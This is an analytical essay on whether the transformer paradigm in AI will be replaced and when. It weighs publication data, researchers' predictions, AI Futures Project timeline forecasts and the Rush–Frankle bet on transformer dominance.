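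The growth in papers does seem to come mainly from more people writing them. In *Behind the Paper Explosion*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) split credit for each computer-science paper equally among its authors, so that the number of papers equals the number of authors times their average output. That average barely changed, because newcomers wrote less while established authors wrote more.

AI's own contribution is harder to include. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, converts this into a 1.7-times speedup from AI alone. If paradigm shifts came 1.7 times as fast, the median wait counting from the transformer would fall from 9 years to 5.3. But a laboratory can move faster by running more experiments on its existing method, which would not bring a replacement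 any closer.

### Breakthroughs that narrow the search

The calculation with growing effort assumes that extra researchers spread out over new ideas. Lu and colleagues tested something close to this with 7.2 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025. They took the ten most distinctive keywords from each abstract and used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly each year's papers were spread over the keywords. The coefficient is 0 when all keywords are equally common and approaches 1 when a few account for nearly all the use. It stayed flat for decades, including the years after AlexNet, then rose from 0.26 in 2017 to 0.33 in 2025. AI's share of the papers rose from 40% to over 55% in the same period.

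They also followed 3.7 million authors and found 918,862 moves between three subfields: AI, systems and theory. Of these, 53.81% ended in AI. A large subfield would receive many moves even if nobody preferred it, but at most 46.19% of the moves can have left AI, so its net inflow was at least 7.6% of all moves. The researchers most likely to move were in mid-career and moderately successful. Peer reviewers' average confidence in their own judgements also fell, from 3.9 to 2.9 on a five-point scale.

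Lu and colleagues track how paradigms rise and decline by treating each noun as an idea. A noun becomes established when it appears in at least ten papers in each of two consecutive years, and it counts as dead after three years without that status. AlexNet and the transformer were each followed by a burst of new nouns and then a decline. They fitted a logistic curve to the number of active nouns in each cycle. The curve's ceiling rose with each breakthrough, but the number of active nouns later fell below it, modestly after AlexNet and severely after the transformer. They see the start of a similar drop after large language models but say the period since 2022 is too short for a definite claim. They found the same cycle in structural biology, after the imaging method cryo-electron microscopy and the protein-structure program AlphaFold.

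The next breakthrough may have to combine ideas that the current paradigm hasn't absorbed, and a field that converges on one approach uses up those ideas. If so, doubling the number of researchers would much less than double the search, and the current paradigm could last longer than Lindy's law predicts.

The evidence for the narrowing is much stronger than the evidence for the delay. Popular AI's *Study of 7.2 million papers* (2026) points out that researchers can describe a new method in familiar words, and that a fashionable term may not represent a discovery. The data also exclude most of companies' unpublished work, and many recent advances began in companies. Lu and colleagues don't claim to predict the next breakthrough, and say that neither publication data nor peer review reliably identifies the work that will start it.

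AI's own history also fits their explanation poorly. The transformer's attention mechanism came from systems already in mainstream deep learning. Reasoning models appeared in 2024, after seven years of growing concentration, and reused the transformer. Narrowing doesn't seem to prevent shifts that build on the dominant method, but it could still delay a shift that has to come from outside that method, the kind LeCun and Marcus expect.

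### Does a successor start where the old method stops?

Alexander also claims that a new paradigm would continue the trend from the point where language models stalled, at the same rate. Laboratories have little reason to risk a change while scaling works. If scaling stops working, he expects a few months of confusion while they try the proposals they already have. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but he says most of that time went into scaling up. A laboratory that already has the chips could give a new method enough compute to train a model the size of a human brain.

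Reasoning models fit this account well. OpenAI could add reinforcement learning to a model it had already pretrained, without starting over. Epoch AI's curves suggest that progress then sped up, so a forecaster who assumed a constant rate would have underestimated it.

Replacing the transformer would be harder. Developers would have to pretrain a new model from scratch and learn the settings that make it scale, which took years for transformers. They would also need to know that the new model still works at large scale. Mamba and Kolmogorov–Arnold networks both looked better in early tests than in later ones. Similarly, when the chip industry expected optical lithography to fail, it had several candidate replacements ready, but most never reached mass production.

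The claim also matters for interpreting the nine-year wait, which is good evidence that a successor is hard to find only if laboratories have looked hard for one. If they haven't, a serious search might succeed quickly. Readers of Astral Codex Ten disagreed about how hard laboratories were looking. One expected them to enter an intense research phase all at once if scaling ran out. Another replied that they were already working on every available avenue because they were in a race.

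The same readers argued about continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning from experience after its release. Developers currently freeze a model's parameters before releasing it. Some commenters, following the researcher Steven Byrnes, argued that developers can't turn a model trained by imitation into a true continual learner, because a continual learner has to learn that way from the start. Others thought the obstacle was mostly economic, because a company that replaces its model every few months gains little by letting each copy learn separately. If Byrnes is right, developers can't build the successor by extending language models. If the obstacle is mostly economic, laboratories could add continual learning when they had a reason to.

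### What sceptics and optimists predict

LeCun's alternative is a world model, which he says lets an AI agent "predict the consequences of its own actions". He left Meta, where he was chief AI scientist, in 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs in Paris (O'Brien, 2026, *Top developers are pivoting from chatbots to physical AI*). At the World Economic Forum in January 2025, he predicted that the current paradigm would last another three to five years, which would end it between 2028 and 2030. Fei-Fei Li, the founder of World Labs, makes a milder case, saying that language models learn the statistical structure of text, while world models learn the structure of space and time. She also warns that the term "world model" covers very different things, from programs that render convincing video to ones that plan a robot's movements.

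World models may not replace the transformer even if they succeed. V-JEPA, a prototype that LeCun's group built at Meta, uses transformers to process video. The shift would then be in what a model learns to predict, just as RLHF changed the training target but kept the architecture.

Marcus, a cognitive scientist, expects AGI to combine insights from deep learning with something else. This prediction is hard to test because language models already write and run ordinary computer programs while answering. His supporters and opponents could disagree about whether that is the combination he predicted or just a language model using a tool.

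Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was returning to an "age of research". He thought a system that learns as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away. Jerry Tworek, who had led work on reasoning models at OpenAI, left in January 2026, saying that he wanted to explore research that was hard to do there. He has since started a company, Core Automation, to work on models that keep learning. His departure is some evidence that laboratories neglect ideas outside their main programme, though his new company shows that such ideas can attract people and money elsewhere.

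Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also expects a successor. *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* quotes him telling students that another architecture remains to be found, one that would improve on transformers as much as transformers improved on LSTMs. The essay argues that the transformer's worst properties, such as compute that grows with the square of the text's length, are mathematical limits rather than engineering problems. But these limits don't determine when a successor will arrive, and hybrids with Mamba layers already avoid some of that compute.

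Others think present methods may be enough, and their timelines became much shorter in late 2026. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, forecasts that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, defined as AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without it. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and also lists many sceptics.

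| View | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Language models cease to be the core of leading AI systems by about 2030 | Language models still at the core in 2030, including in robots |
| Marcus | AGI combines deep learning with a different kind of method | AGI from a scaled-up neural network that works without outside programs |
| Sutskever | Human-like learning comes between 2030 and 2045 and needs new research | A larger version of today's models learning new skills as efficiently as people before 2030 |
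| Tworek | Models that keep learning need work outside the main laboratories' programmes | A main laboratory adding continual learning to an ordinary language model |
| AI Futures Project | A superhuman AI researcher in 2027, without a large deliberate slowdown | 2027 ending without one, and without such a slowdown |

The optimists' prediction will be tested soonest. If it fails in 2027, that would show the forecast was too early, but not that AI needs a new paradigm, because compute or data could also have run short. Success would be more informative, since there would be much less reason to ask what AGI still lacks. It wouldn't completely refute Sutskever or LeCun, because AI researchers might themselves find the missing paradigm.

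### How timeline models treat unknown paradigms

The AI Futures Project's model doesn't give a date for the next paradigm. It combines growth in compute and in software efficiency into effective compute, and estimates how much effective compute each milestone requires. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain that the original version set the requirement for fully automated coding from METR's time horizons. They acknowledged that nobody knows what horizon would be long enough, or whether any finite horizon would be. In August they added two other ways to set the requirement, based on how much AI speeds up software engineers and on AI companies' revenue.

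A model that extends past growth in software efficiency includes the effects of paradigm shifts without representing them separately. The switch to the transformer accounts for 72% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed for 2012 to 2023. The model therefore assumes that gains of that size will continue, whether from refinements, a transformer advantage that keeps growing with scale, or another shift.

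The forecasters use their own judgement, separately from the model, to allow for unknown obstacles. When the group launched the model, Eli Lifland put his own median date for fully automated coding at mid-2032, compared with the model's late 2030, mainly because of limitations and mistakes he might have missed and a possible shortage of data. Daniel Kokotajlo thought continual learning and data efficiency were the two most plausible limits of the current paradigm, but doubted that AI needed either to greatly speed up its own development.

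The next surprise went the other way. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance of an AI speedup of 1.7 times or more by November 2026. After METR's report, the group kept only the simulated futures that matched the estimated speedup. In those futures, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations of recent trends in research judgement, the automation of Anthropic's work and reported productivity gains gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

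The forecasting methods agree fairly well, but all of them continue recent trends or adjust the model to fit a recent estimate, so none would show in advance that current AI methods were about to stop producing progress. Filtering the model also makes it depend heavily on METR's estimate, which is very uncertain. If a superhuman AI researcher did require a shift as large as the transformer, Lindy's law would give that shift only about a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. The forecast therefore rests mainly on the judgement that no such shift is needed.

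### Bets on the transformer's replacement

A few people have made forecasts about the transformer that others can check on a fixed date. The best known is a wager between Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech and Jonathan Frankle, then at Harvard. According to Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, Frankle wins if a transformer-like model still holds the best results on most language-processing benchmarks on 1 January 2027. Rush bet that it wouldn't.

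Rush explained his side of the bet in October 2022 on a podcast with Chris Potts of Stanford (Potts, 2022). He had been impressed by S4, a state-space model and a forerunner of Mamba. While preparing a talk, he had also concluded that nothing important about the transformer's core design had changed in five years. He took the bet because he was optimistic that someone in a small laboratory could find something radically new, but he already thought he would lose. Training a very large model requires planning years ahead, so developers avoid major changes even if a better design exists. Chipmakers then build their hardware around the transformer, which makes alternatives even harder to explore.

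By Lindy's law, Frankle had a 56% chance of winning his bet on the transformer, which was 5.3 years old in October 2022 and had to last another 4.2 years. The same formula gave 73% in May 2024, when the forecasting site Metaculus opened a nearly identical question. An early copy of that question showed a community forecast of 72% from 13 people. The forecast later reached 98%, from 19 people, so with less than a month left, Frankle looks almost certain to win.

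Much depended on how a transformer was defined. According to a trader on Manifold, Rush said that a mixture of experts counts as a transformer if the experts are transformers. Another trader asked about hybrids such as Jamba. Rush was unsure in 2022 whether a diffusion model made of transformer blocks would count. Manifold's *Significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture by 2027?* excludes changes like mixture of experts but accepts diffusion language models and major fusions of a transformer with other components. A hybrid could therefore preserve the transformer's lead in one bet and count as a new architecture in the other.

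Markets on later dates have attracted few traders or use vaguer terms. Manifold's *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?* has shown 16%, with about five traders. Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* has shown 51%, which is effectively even odds.

The Rush–Frankle bet also shows that a forecast about architecture can be correct and still miss major changes in AI. Between the bet and its deadline, RLHF turned language models into products for hundreds of millions of people, and reasoning models gave developers a new input to scale. Neither replaced the transformer, so neither helped Rush. One Manifold trader stopped betting against the transformer because they expected researchers to shift from seeking new architectures to improving reinforcement learning.
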